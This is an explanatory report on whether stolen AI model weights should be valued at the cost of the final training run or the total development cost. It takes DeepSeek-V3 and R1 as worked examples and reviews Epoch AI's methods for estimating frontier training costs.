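# What stolen AI model weights are worth: final training run or total development cost

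## What does it mean to put a replacement value on a stolen model?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the plan of how those numbers fit together, they are enough to run the model, and they are stored in files that an intruder or a disloyal employee can copy. Someone pricing such a theft can use either the cost of the final training run, meaning the computing that produced the model, or the total development cost, which also includes failed runs, small experiments, data and staff. The total can be ten times the cost of the final run or more, and people quote both figures as what a model "cost". The $5.6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its model DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final training run.

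The choice matters to companies deciding how much to spend on protecting a model and to courts awarding damages. RAND (2024) found that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their day had already leaked irretrievably: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what the field should do first. A national strategy to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked highest for importance.

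### How a developer makes weights, and why a copy runs

A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. Text goes in as numbers, each layer multiplies and adds them using its weights, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training compares each prediction with the token that really came next, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text.

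Nobody knows beforehand which data, architecture and settings will work best at full size, so the developer first trains many small models. Some of these runs are ablations, in which the developer removes or changes one ingredient, such as the share of computer code in the training text, to see what it contributes. Some larger attempts go wrong, and the developer abandons them. The result of all this work is a recipe, a set of choices the developer trusts enough to spend a lot of money on.

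The final training run has two stages. Pretraining is the longer one, in which the model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour by giving it good answers to imitate, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. It takes less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour, though machine-made training examples are reducing the labour needed.

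Three measures help convert the computing in a training run into a cost. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) measures the computing used in training as a total number of FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, the usual unit for billing. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose an invented run costs $50 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That pays for 25 million GPU-hours, or 20,000 chips for 52 days. If each chip peaks at 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40%, one GPU-hour delivers 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP and the whole run delivers 3.6 × 10^25.

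Where a training run begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission's guidelines on training compute, as PPC Land reported in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, cover all computing that contributes directly to changes in the weights, and they include the generation of synthetic data (training examples produced by a computer). For the same model, a developer who books synthetic data as research will report a cheaper final run than one who books it as training.

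A copy can run without repeating any of this work. Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes only the multiplying and adding. The weights no longer change, because the file already holds the result of the comparing and shifting. Besides the weights, RAND lists only two things a thief needs, the architecture and computing for inference. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from them. RAND put the price of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, the $78 million reported for training OpenAI's GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

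*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, calls a competitor's marginal cost of serving a stolen model negligible. That is about right for a single answer, but a service with millions of users still needs a great many chips, and newer reasoning models work through long intermediate steps that make each answer more expensive.

### Four different costs

Historical cost is what the owner spent, as documented in its records, at the prices of the time. It includes all spending that resulted from failed approaches or bad luck.

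*International Valuation Standards* (2024), the International Valuation Standards Council's rulebook for professional valuers, defines reproduction cost as the cost of recreating a replica of an asset. It defines replacement cost as the cost of a similar asset of equivalent utility, of current design and made with current cost-effective methods. For intangible assets, the standards lean towards replacement cost. Software, for example, can be reproduced exactly, but its value generally lies in what it does rather than in its exact lines of code. This reasoning fits model weights closely, because almost everyone who wants them wants what the model can do, not one particular set of billions of numbers. The replacement method assumes that a buyer would pay no more than the cost of a substitute that performs comparably well.

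Reproduction cost is appropriate when a modern equivalent would cost more than a replica, or when only a replica would work. An attacker looking for ways around the safeguards on one company's chatbot might need a replica, since a different model would have different weak points.

Under the valuation standards, actual spending may need adjusting to remove unusual costs that would not arise in creating an equivalent asset, so a failed training run should count only if a typical developer would have had a similar failure. Valuers also deduct for obsolescence, which can come quickly to a model once newer ones overtake it. They may add an opportunity cost for the time a builder must do without the asset, such as the eighteen months a rival might need to catch up. IVSC treats the cost approach as a fallback for when no other approach works satisfactorily. Stolen weights are a reasonable candidate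 for it because frontier developers rarely sell their weights outright, which leaves few prices to compare, and a thief's future income is very hard to predict.

Avoided cost is the spending that a thief escapes by stealing instead of developing. The closest method in valuation standards is one for pricing cost savings, which IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026) renames the "cost savings or avoided cost method". It takes the present value of the costs an owner or user expects to avoid by having the asset, compared with a scenario in which the asset is not available, and subtracts any extra costs that come with it. IVSC wrote this for lawful users, with examples such as avoided licence fees, but it can also be applied to a thief. The result depends mostly on the comparison scenario, which is what this particular thief would have done without the stolen model. Historical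 cost depends instead on the owner, and replacement cost on the state of the art.

### One invented model and two rivals

Suppose the $50 million run above came at the end of a $500 million programme, with the other $450 million spent on failed runs, small experiments, data and staff. A year later, somebody steals the weights. Chip prices have stayed flat, but better published methods have halved the computing needed to train a model of this quality.

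Two hypothetical thieves each spend $5 million on the break-in and getting the copy to run. The first knows the recipe, perhaps because it has hired some of the owner's engineers, and already has comparable data and a team able to follow the recipe. The second is competent but does not know which of the owner's thousands of choices mattered. In this example, the second could build an equally useful model for $200 million by starting from published techniques and open-weight models, which anyone may download.

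| | Rival that knows the recipe | Rival that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | $500 million | $500 million |
| Reproduction cost | $50 million | $500 million |
| Replacement cost | $25 million | $200 million |
| Avoided cost | $20 million | $195 million |

Historical cost is the same in both columns because it depends only on what the owner spent. Reproduction cost is ten times as high for the uninformed rival, because the informed rival repeats only the run, while the uninformed one must also repeat the search that led to it. The uninformed rival would spend $500 million if it had the owner's luck, but it could not reproduce the exact weights at any price, because that would require the same data in the same order. Replacement cost is lower for both, since neither has to develop the model the way the owner did last year. Avoided cost is replacement cost less the $5 million. The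 chips for running the model do not affect it, because each rival would have needed them for a model of its own.

A valuer following IVSC standards would produce one number rather than two columns, based on the costs that a typical participant would incur. Someone must first decide which of these two rivals is typical, and much of the disagreement about stolen weights is about that choice.

Avoided cost can also differ greatly from replacement cost. If the uninformed rival would never have built a model, the theft saves it nothing. If it has poor access to chips and would have spent $300 million, it avoids $295 million. If $175 million of its $200 million would have gone to research, and it still plans to do that research so it can build later models by itself, the theft spares it only a $25 million training run. It then comes out $20 million ahead, the same as the rival that had the recipe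 from the start.

### The owner still has the model

None of the four quantities measures what the owner loses. After the theft, the owner can still run the model and sell access to it. James Lewis and Stewart Baker made this point about computer espionage in general, in a study for the security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. IP-Watch's *Report Challenges Assumptions on IP Valuation and Cybercrime* (2013) quotes them as saying that such spying is not a zero-sum game and that "Stolen information is not really gone." The owner of the hypothetical model loses little if the thief never uses the file, but could lose more than $500 million if the thief undercuts its prices for years.

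Some evidence suggests that a victim can lose far more from a theft than the thief gains. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) compiles 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years. Firms that spies had targeted without success showed no such fall, which makes it more likely that the theft itself caused the damage. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60% over a decade. China was the beneficiary in 80% of the cases, yet Chinese exports in those sectors showed no net gain.

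A thief might gain more than exports, since a stolen technique can also serve a home market or an army. The 40% figure is also a poor guide to AI companies, because revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research and whose key technology is settled. Frontier AI is very different, though the mismatch between loss and gain plausibly applies there too.

### The two candidate answers

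The best short argument for valuing stolen weights at the cost of the final training run is that the thief gets only what that run produced. The file does not include the laboratory's notes, data or people, so it gives the thief this model and only limited help with making the next one. A serious rival pays for its own experiments both before and after the theft, so the theft saves it the cost of the run. An outsider can also check the figure by multiplying GPU-hours by a price. RAND used training costs of this sort to convey how much computing goes into a set of weights, citing $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

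Supporters of total development cost can reply that $50 million is the price of the run only for somebody who already knows which run to do, and the owner learned that through experiments and failures. A thief who copies the weights benefits from that search without being able to explain any of the choices made in it, which is why *CloakLM* describes weights as accumulated investment in a compact, ready-to-run form. Sella Nevo, director of RAND's Meselson Center and an author of its study, told Luisa Rodriguez in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief bypasses at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and "probably in practice a lot more" in talent and infrastructure that direct training costs leave out.

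On that view, the cost of the final training run is the minimum replacement value. The more of the search a rival would have to repeat, the higher the right figure is. The owner's accounts cannot show how much a rival would have to repeat, because they record only what the search cost the first time.

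## What did DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million pay for?

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. V3's weights are public, so nobody needs to steal them, but the model is a good test case for pricing weights because DeepSeek published the chip time used in the final training run and many details of the earlier work. The $5.6 million was a fair price for that run's computing.

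### How DeepSeek calculated the figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts the GPU-hours that training took on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion. A shorter stage, context extension, then raised the model's maximum input from 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Post-training took the equivalent of about two and a half hours on the whole cluster.

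| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek added that the total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data."

The $5.6 million figure multiplies measured chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. The company therefore probably never paid anybody $5.6 million for this run. A rental price is still a reasonable way to estimate the run's share of the chips' cost. At $2 an hour, a chip in constant use would earn about $17,500 a year, enough to pay back a $30,000 purchase price in under two years,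 ignoring electricity and other running costs.

### Could the run really have been that cheap?

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. Each token passes through one shared expert and 8 of the 256 others in such a layer. As a result, only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are active for any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For pretraining, that gives:

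6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, this comes to about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 3.4 × 10^14 per second on each GPU. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits instead of the usual sixteen and roughly doubles a chip's top speed. DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the chips as the SXM version of the H800, which has an FP8 peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so utilisation was about 17%. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, calculated 23% because it assumed the chips were the slower PCIe version, which peaks at 1.5 × 10^15.

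Both percentages are low, which is reassuring, because leaving chip time out of the count would have made the speed per chip look suspiciously high. Epoch AI was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive. The likely reason is that the model's experts sit on different chips, which have to keep exchanging data. The H800's fast links to neighbouring chips carry less than half as much data per second as the H100's. DeepSeek's engineers found that the chips would spend about as long communicating as calculating, so they designed a schedule that let the chips do both at once.

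*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas relating a model's size to its training needs to estimate 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. Its cost estimate was much further off, at $2.9 million against the reported $5.6 million, mainly because it assumed a price of less than $1.20 per GPU-hour.

Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size, but only DeepSeek knows how much text it used to train the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised this point in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, though he accepted the $6 million figure at face value. If DeepSeek had used twice the 14.8 trillion tokens it reported, the training run would have cost about $11 million. Epoch AI judged the reported number normal for a model of this size and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. Some sceptics had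 pointed out that V3 beat Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took around twice as much computing to train. Epoch AI attributed this to V3's better methods.

### What the bill leaves out

Like other developers, DeepSeek did most of its testing on small models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that testing every idea at full size would have cost too much. The published $5.6 million covers only the single full-size training run at the end.

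The technical report gives enough detail to estimate the cost of some of the earlier tests. DeepSeek tested three techniques: predicting two tokens at once, a new way of spreading work evenly among the experts, and FP8 arithmetic. For each technique, it trained models with and without the change at two sizes. The smaller models had about 16 billion weights and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The larger ones had about 230 billion weights and trained on 0.54 to 0.9 trillion tokens. If these were twelve separate runs, they took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in total by the six-operations rule. That is nearly a fifth of the final pretraining run, or about $1 million at the same speed and price.

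DeepSeek also reported that when it tried a coarser way of rounding numbers to FP8 on a 16-billion-weight model, the training diverged, meaning that the model's errors grew instead of shrinking. That run used about 300 billion tokens and, by the same calculation, cost only around $7,000. The same mistake in the final run could have cost hundreds of times as much. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version during the final run, and cheap failures like this one are probably part of the reason.

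DeepSeek wrote up only some of its experiments. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that V3's pretraining experiments probably used two to four times the computing in DeepSeek's table, or $11 million to $22 million worth at DeepSeek's price. Lambert reasoned that a laboratory normally does thousands of very small runs before a big one. The estimate rests on common practice in the field, not inside knowledge of DeepSeek, but Lambert has relevant experience. Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a post-training recipe for a model called Tülu 3, and an account like DeepSeek's would include only one of them.

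V3 also took its basic architecture from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024. One of the main components, a way of reducing the memory a model needs when it runs, took a team several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues. V2 was a product in its own right, so it isn't obvious what share of that work's cost should count toward V3.

DeepSeek also trained V3 on the output of another unreleased model. This was an internal member of its R1 series, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. During post-training, DeepSeek used it to generate solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, then trained V3 on a filtered selection of them. When DeepSeek tried this method, called distillation, on an older model, the score on a standard mathematics test rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and the score on a coding test from 31.1 to 37.4. The $10,000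 for post-training can hardly include the cost of developing the R1 model.

The table also excludes pay. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought they could easily cost more than $10 million a year. The report also lists about 30 data annotators. Collecting and cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens must have cost money too, but DeepSeek gave no figure.

The final run, Lambert's range for experiments and $10 million for a year of pay total $27 million to $38 million, roughly five to seven times the published figure. This sum is crude because it omits the data, the work on V2 and the R1-series teacher, and because it counts a full year of salaries toward V3 although the same people worked on other models.

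### The cost of all DeepSeek's chips is no better

The best-known attempt to correct the $5.6 million figure overcorrected. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. The total is more than 450 times the published training cost.

The estimate assumes DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and its export versions. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, with orders for many more H20s, a weaker version that Nvidia could still sell to China. SemiAnalysis got these numbers from its own model of the chip market, not from DeepSeek's accounts. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading, research, training and serving customers. Amodei repeated the figure of 50,000, though he could not be certain it was true, and valued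 the chips at about $1 billion.

DeepSeek's description of a much smaller cluster does not contradict this, because a company can own or share 50,000 chips and still train a model on 2,048 of them. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek wrote that the network used to train V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that policy and regulatory constraints had limited it to just over 2,000. According to Patel and colleagues, some of the other chips were in different places.

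Even if the estimate is right, charging the whole stock to V3 is wrong, because 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours a year and V3's final run used 0.6% of that. Including experiments at the top of Lambert's range would raise V3's share to about 3%. The remaining GPU-hours went to other models or other users, or went unused. The servers also kept most of their value after the run ended, and DeepSeek could use them to train the next model.

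Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million to one part of a product's bill of materials. In those terms, the $1.6 billion is more like the price of the factory. A rival could use that figure to estimate how much capital it may need to become a company like DeepSeek, but a thief who copies one model's weights doesn't get the servers that money bought.

Lambert suggested an intermediate figure of around $500 million for a year of DeepSeek's operations. This is closer to a development budget because it counts one year's use of the chips instead of their full price, but it still covers everything the company did that year. Calculating V3's share would require dividing the cost of chips and staff among V2, V3, R1, customer service and several abandoned ideas, and only DeepSeek has the records to do that.

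### How the number travelled

On the day of the release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model, at least by 2024 standards, for less than $6 million. This was correct for the final training run. He also noted that Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which was a fair comparison because both numbers describe the same kind of thing.

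Other comparisons were much looser. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put the $5.6 million at one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. The NZ Herald gave it as the cost of R1, the reasoning model that brought DeepSeek worldwide attention after its release in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Gavin Baker, an American investor, called a $6 million price for R1 very misleading and quoted DeepSeek's own statement that its figure excluded earlier research. By then Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17%.

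Lambert called it "deceptive" to assign the model a cost based on the market price of its final training run. Lambert was criticizing how the public used the number, and later added a note acknowledging that DeepSeek had openly stated what the figure excluded. Lambert also thought the number was very useful for judging how efficiently a company uses its chips.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because the billions pay for whole companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model in Amodei's view, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3's run cost about a fifth as much. Amodei added that the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was somewhat weaker than American models trained the year before. Given both, a training cost about an eighth of theirs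 would have been normal.

Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and his essay argues for stricter limits on chip exports to China. His figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training cost is also vague and comes from Anthropic itself. But the argument for comparing like costs with like does not depend on trusting Anthropic. Both companies had far more chips than they used for their best-known models, and used the rest to develop ideas and to train larger models that were not yet ready or had needed more than one attempt.

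### R1 for $294,000

DeepSeek published an even lower figure in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the training took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero, a first version trained by rewarding correct answers without first showing it worked examples, accounted for $202,000 of this. Creating training examples cost another $10,000, and training R1 itself cost $82,000.

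All of this work started from the finished base version of V3. Adding V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million, so the $294,000 is around 5% of the computing cost of the final runs behind R1. The table counts only H800 hours, so it leaves out salaries and the preparatory experiments DeepSeek mentioned, which used a 30-billion-weight model on older A100 chips.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report, said the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, although its subheading said the company had made the model for $300,000. CTV News compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. Altman was talking about building models from scratch, so the comparison leaves out the base model, which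 took most of DeepSeek's computing.

In January, Patel and colleagues had suggested that DeepSeek was silent about R1's computing because disclosing it would have shown that the company had more chips than its public account implied. DeepSeek eventually settled the question by disclosing that it had used 512 chips, a quarter of the V3 cluster, for less than two weeks. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for the same work, more than three times the disclosed cost, but had warned that it was guessing how many answers the model generated in each training step.

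The R1 table also covers more than the V3 table. It includes R1-Zero, a separate model that produced some of R1's training data. Under a strict definition of the final run, DeepSeek could have left R1-Zero out as research and reported $92,000. V3's post-training used solutions from an early R1-series model, while R1 started from V3's weights and reused part of V3's training data. Neither published figure includes the cost of the other model's contribution.

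### Later models with small price tags

In June 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax reported an efficient new method for training its reasoning model M1. The headline figure was $0.53 million, the cost of renting 512 H800 GPUs for three weeks. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) accurately describes this as the rental cost of a full run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

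That stage came late in M1's development. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, labels the $0.53 million "RL stage" and also lists 7.5 trillion tokens of further pretraining, without a cost. M1 has 46 billion active weights, so the extra pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed and price of V3's run, that would cost roughly $3.4 million, more than six times the figure MiniMax reported. The total would be higher still with the cost of the earlier MiniMax model that M1 started from. A reader who looks only at the dollar amounts in the guide could conclude that M1 cost a tenth as much as V3.

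Developers outside China also follow this convention. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the versions that led to the released model. It also lists what that figure excludes: tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations, experimental branches and the computing used for translation. This is more specific than DeepSeek's one sentence and a better example for other developers. But the paper gives no hours for the excluded work, so readers still can't calculate the total development cost.

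Lambert wrote that if V3 had come with its full training data and code, the published cost would have been true at face value. Other capable companies would then have been like the hypothetical rival that knows the recipe. DeepSeek released the weights and an unusually detailed report, but not the data, so those companies would have had to pay for some of the missing work. The figure was a sound price for the training run, but many readers took it as the cost of developing a model like V3.

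## How do outsiders estimate what a frontier training run costs?

DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, so anyone could repeat the cost calculation. Most frontier developers don't publish how much chip time a model took or what they paid for that time, so outsiders have to estimate both. The price depends heavily on whether the developer rents its chips, already owns them or has to buy them first.

### Three prices for one run

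Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford developed the standard methods using models released up to the end of 2023. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) selects 41 models that were each in the top ten for training compute when released. It also compiles 142 historical chip prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

The simplest method is to price the hardware a developer would have to buy:

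purchase cost = number of chips × full cost per chip

An installed chip costs about twice as much as the bare chip. The server, with its processors, memory and internal links, multiplies the price by about 1.64, and the network between servers multiplies it again by 1.23. An Nvidia A100, which sold for $15,000 in 2020, therefore cost about $30,000 installed.

A developer still has the chips when training ends, so the amortised method charges the run only for the value the chips lose while it lasts. They lose value because newer chips do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year, 72% of that after two, and so on:

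value at start of run = purchase cost × 0.72^(years since the chip became available)

amortised cost = value at start of run × years of chip use × 0.32

The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip is losing value when the run begins. The chip's value shrinks over time, so the loss over a whole year would be 28%, not 32%. For runs of a few months, applying the rate to the starting value throughout makes little difference. An A100 that enters a run 21 months after it became available is worth about $17,000 and loses roughly 63 cents an hour.

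Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = GPU-hours × rated power × share of that power drawn × data-centre overhead × electricity price

Cottier and colleagues assumed that Nvidia chips draw 75% of their rated power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 10% to that at the biggest cloud companies and 25% elsewhere. Energy averaged 9% of the amortised total, while the chips made up 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network 17%.

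The third method is the one DeepSeek used:

cloud cost = GPU-hours × rental price per GPU-hour

Cottier and colleagues used the cloud rental price for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted weeks. They had asked cloud companies for quotes and found that large customers can pay much less than the list price. Even so, cloud estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average, partly because a rental price includes the cloud company's profit.

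Estimates of the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 vary widely by method. RAND cited a figure of $78 million, an estimate based on cloud computing prices that Stanford's AI Index published in 2024 using Epoch AI's data.

| Method | GPT-4 | Growth per year, frontier models (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus energy | $40 million | 2.4× (2.0–2.9) |
| Cloud rental | $78 million | 2.5× (2.1–3.1) |
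| Hardware purchase | $800 million | 2.5× (2.1–3.0) |

The gap between $800 million and $40 million follows from the formulas. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about two years after the A100 came out. If the run began 21 months after the chips became available, their value had already fallen to about 57% of the purchase price, or $455 million. Three months of training would reduce that value by another 8%, or about $37 million, and electricity brings the total cost close to $40 million.

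Which of the three prices matters to a potential thief depends on its access to chips. A rival with idle chips would save roughly the amortised cost by stealing the weights, and a rival that rents chips would save the cloud cost. A rival that has no chips and can't rent them would otherwise have to spend the $800 million on hardware, though it would own that hardware afterwards.

### Gemini Ultra and the problem of Google's chips

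Whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Ultra appears more expensive to train depends on the estimation method. Cottier and colleagues estimated the amortised cost of Gemini Ultra's final run at $30 million, less than GPT-4's, but the cloud estimate that RAND cited was nearly $200 million, far more than GPT-4's.

Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own chips, called TPUs, which it rents out but had never sold, so they had no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues worked out a low and a high figure instead. For the fourth generation of TPU, manufacturing alone came to about $2,200 a chip, and a GPU of equal performance would have cost about $12,000. They took the geometric mean, a little over $5,000. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which suits figures several times apart.)

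Google can train a large model for much less than an outsider would pay to rent the same chips. If a rival stole such a model, Google's own cost would be a poor guide to what the rival saved, because the rival can't get TPUs at Google's price. The cost of renting the chips in the cloud is a closer estimate, provided the rival can rent from Google or find something similar.

### How wrong these estimates can be

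Cottier and colleagues simulated the combined effect of their uncertain inputs. The 90% range is 0.3 to 4 times the amortised estimate for a model trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for one trained on TPUs. The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 therefore has a range of $12 million to $160 million, and the $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra has a range of $6 million to $150 million. Purchase cost can be estimated more precisely, to within a factor of two for GPUs, because it doesn't depend on how long the chips ran.

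Most of the uncertainty comes from GPU-hours and chip prices. Roughly doubling the depreciation rate raised the estimates by only 30% on average, because faster depreciation also means the chips are worth less when the run starts.

Few developers have published both the computing they used and what it cost. Cottier and colleagues found two models they could check their estimates against, both large language models from 2022.

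The open research collaboration BigScience trained BLOOM in a final run of 1.16 million A100-hours. The whole project, including experiments and smaller models, had a computing budget of about 3 million euros. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so if it also took 37% of the budget, it cost about $1.2 million. By comparison, the estimate based on cloud prices is $2 million, and the one based on amortised hardware costs is $0.8 million to $0.9 million. This is only a rough test of those methods, because the $1.2 million is itself an estimate based on energy use.

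Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, allows a more direct comparison. Its training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate, $1.5 million, was 25% below that, and the amortised estimate, $0.7 million, was 65% below. Cottier and colleagues suggest that the gap arose either because the cluster cost more per hour than they assumed or because the $2,500 was only approximate.

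| Model | Cost from developers' records | Cloud estimate | Amortised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

Every estimate in the table is within a factor of three of the recorded cost, which is about the accuracy expected from the simulation. The amortised method, which Cottier and colleagues recommend for frontier models, underestimated the cost of both models. That may be because the recorded costs are charges for using a cluster, while the amortised method counts only the cluster's depreciation. The two models also cost only a few million dollars combined, so they can't show how well either method works on a $100 million run.

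The three prices exclude data-centre buildings, interest on the money used to buy chips, and the cost of acquiring training data. They also exclude staff and experiments, which the same paper estimates separately.

### The trend, and what it predicted for 2027

Growth rates are more reliable than the individual cost estimates. If every estimate were half the true cost, the estimated growth rate would still be correct. This is why all three methods agree closely on growth. Amortised cost has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, doubling about every nine months. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose prices are the least certain, raises the annual factor to about three.

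Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They noted that costs might reach that level sooner, because Amodei had said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

Later estimates suggest that he was early. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by Epoch AI, estimates that the final runs for all of OpenAI's releases from its 2024 spending, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. If that is even roughly right, none of those runs cost a billion dollars. The trend also applies only to each year's most expensive models, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has been falling.

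### Few estimates exist for the newest models

Outsiders can't simply look up what 2026's leading models cost. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Epoch AI's database, the usual starting point, lacks training compute figures for about half the models that Our World in Data charts. These include almost every leading model of the past year. The figures Epoch AI does have are usually indirect estimates that can be off by as much as a factor of 30.

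An error that large matters far more than whether the estimate assumes rented or owned chips. The AI Index's 2024 method of multiplying chip time by a cloud price still works, but nobody outside the company knows the chip time for most 2026 models.

Some Chinese companies reveal more. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They converted Epoch AI's FLOP estimates into dollars using assumed ranges for utilisation and rental prices. Their results imply about $32 million for all of MiniMax's 2025 models and $27 million for a year of Z.ai's. Their estimate for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 was $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They considered this reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on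 training the models that earn the most. Revenue share is a sensible check when little else is available, but it does not measure training cost.

### Anthropic says the estimates were too high

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed some information about the company's training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

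Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media. McCandlish also clarified there that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Post-training has become a large part of the work, so a figure for pretraining alone would have been much less informative about the cost of a finished model.

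Anthropic has to be careful when reporting its training compute, because California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models. Ritchie notes that companies have to track training compute for regulators anyway. The disclosure helps Kaplan's argument that compute is a poor measure of capability. But according to a detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25. It would therefore be odd for the company to understate its compute to avoid regulation.

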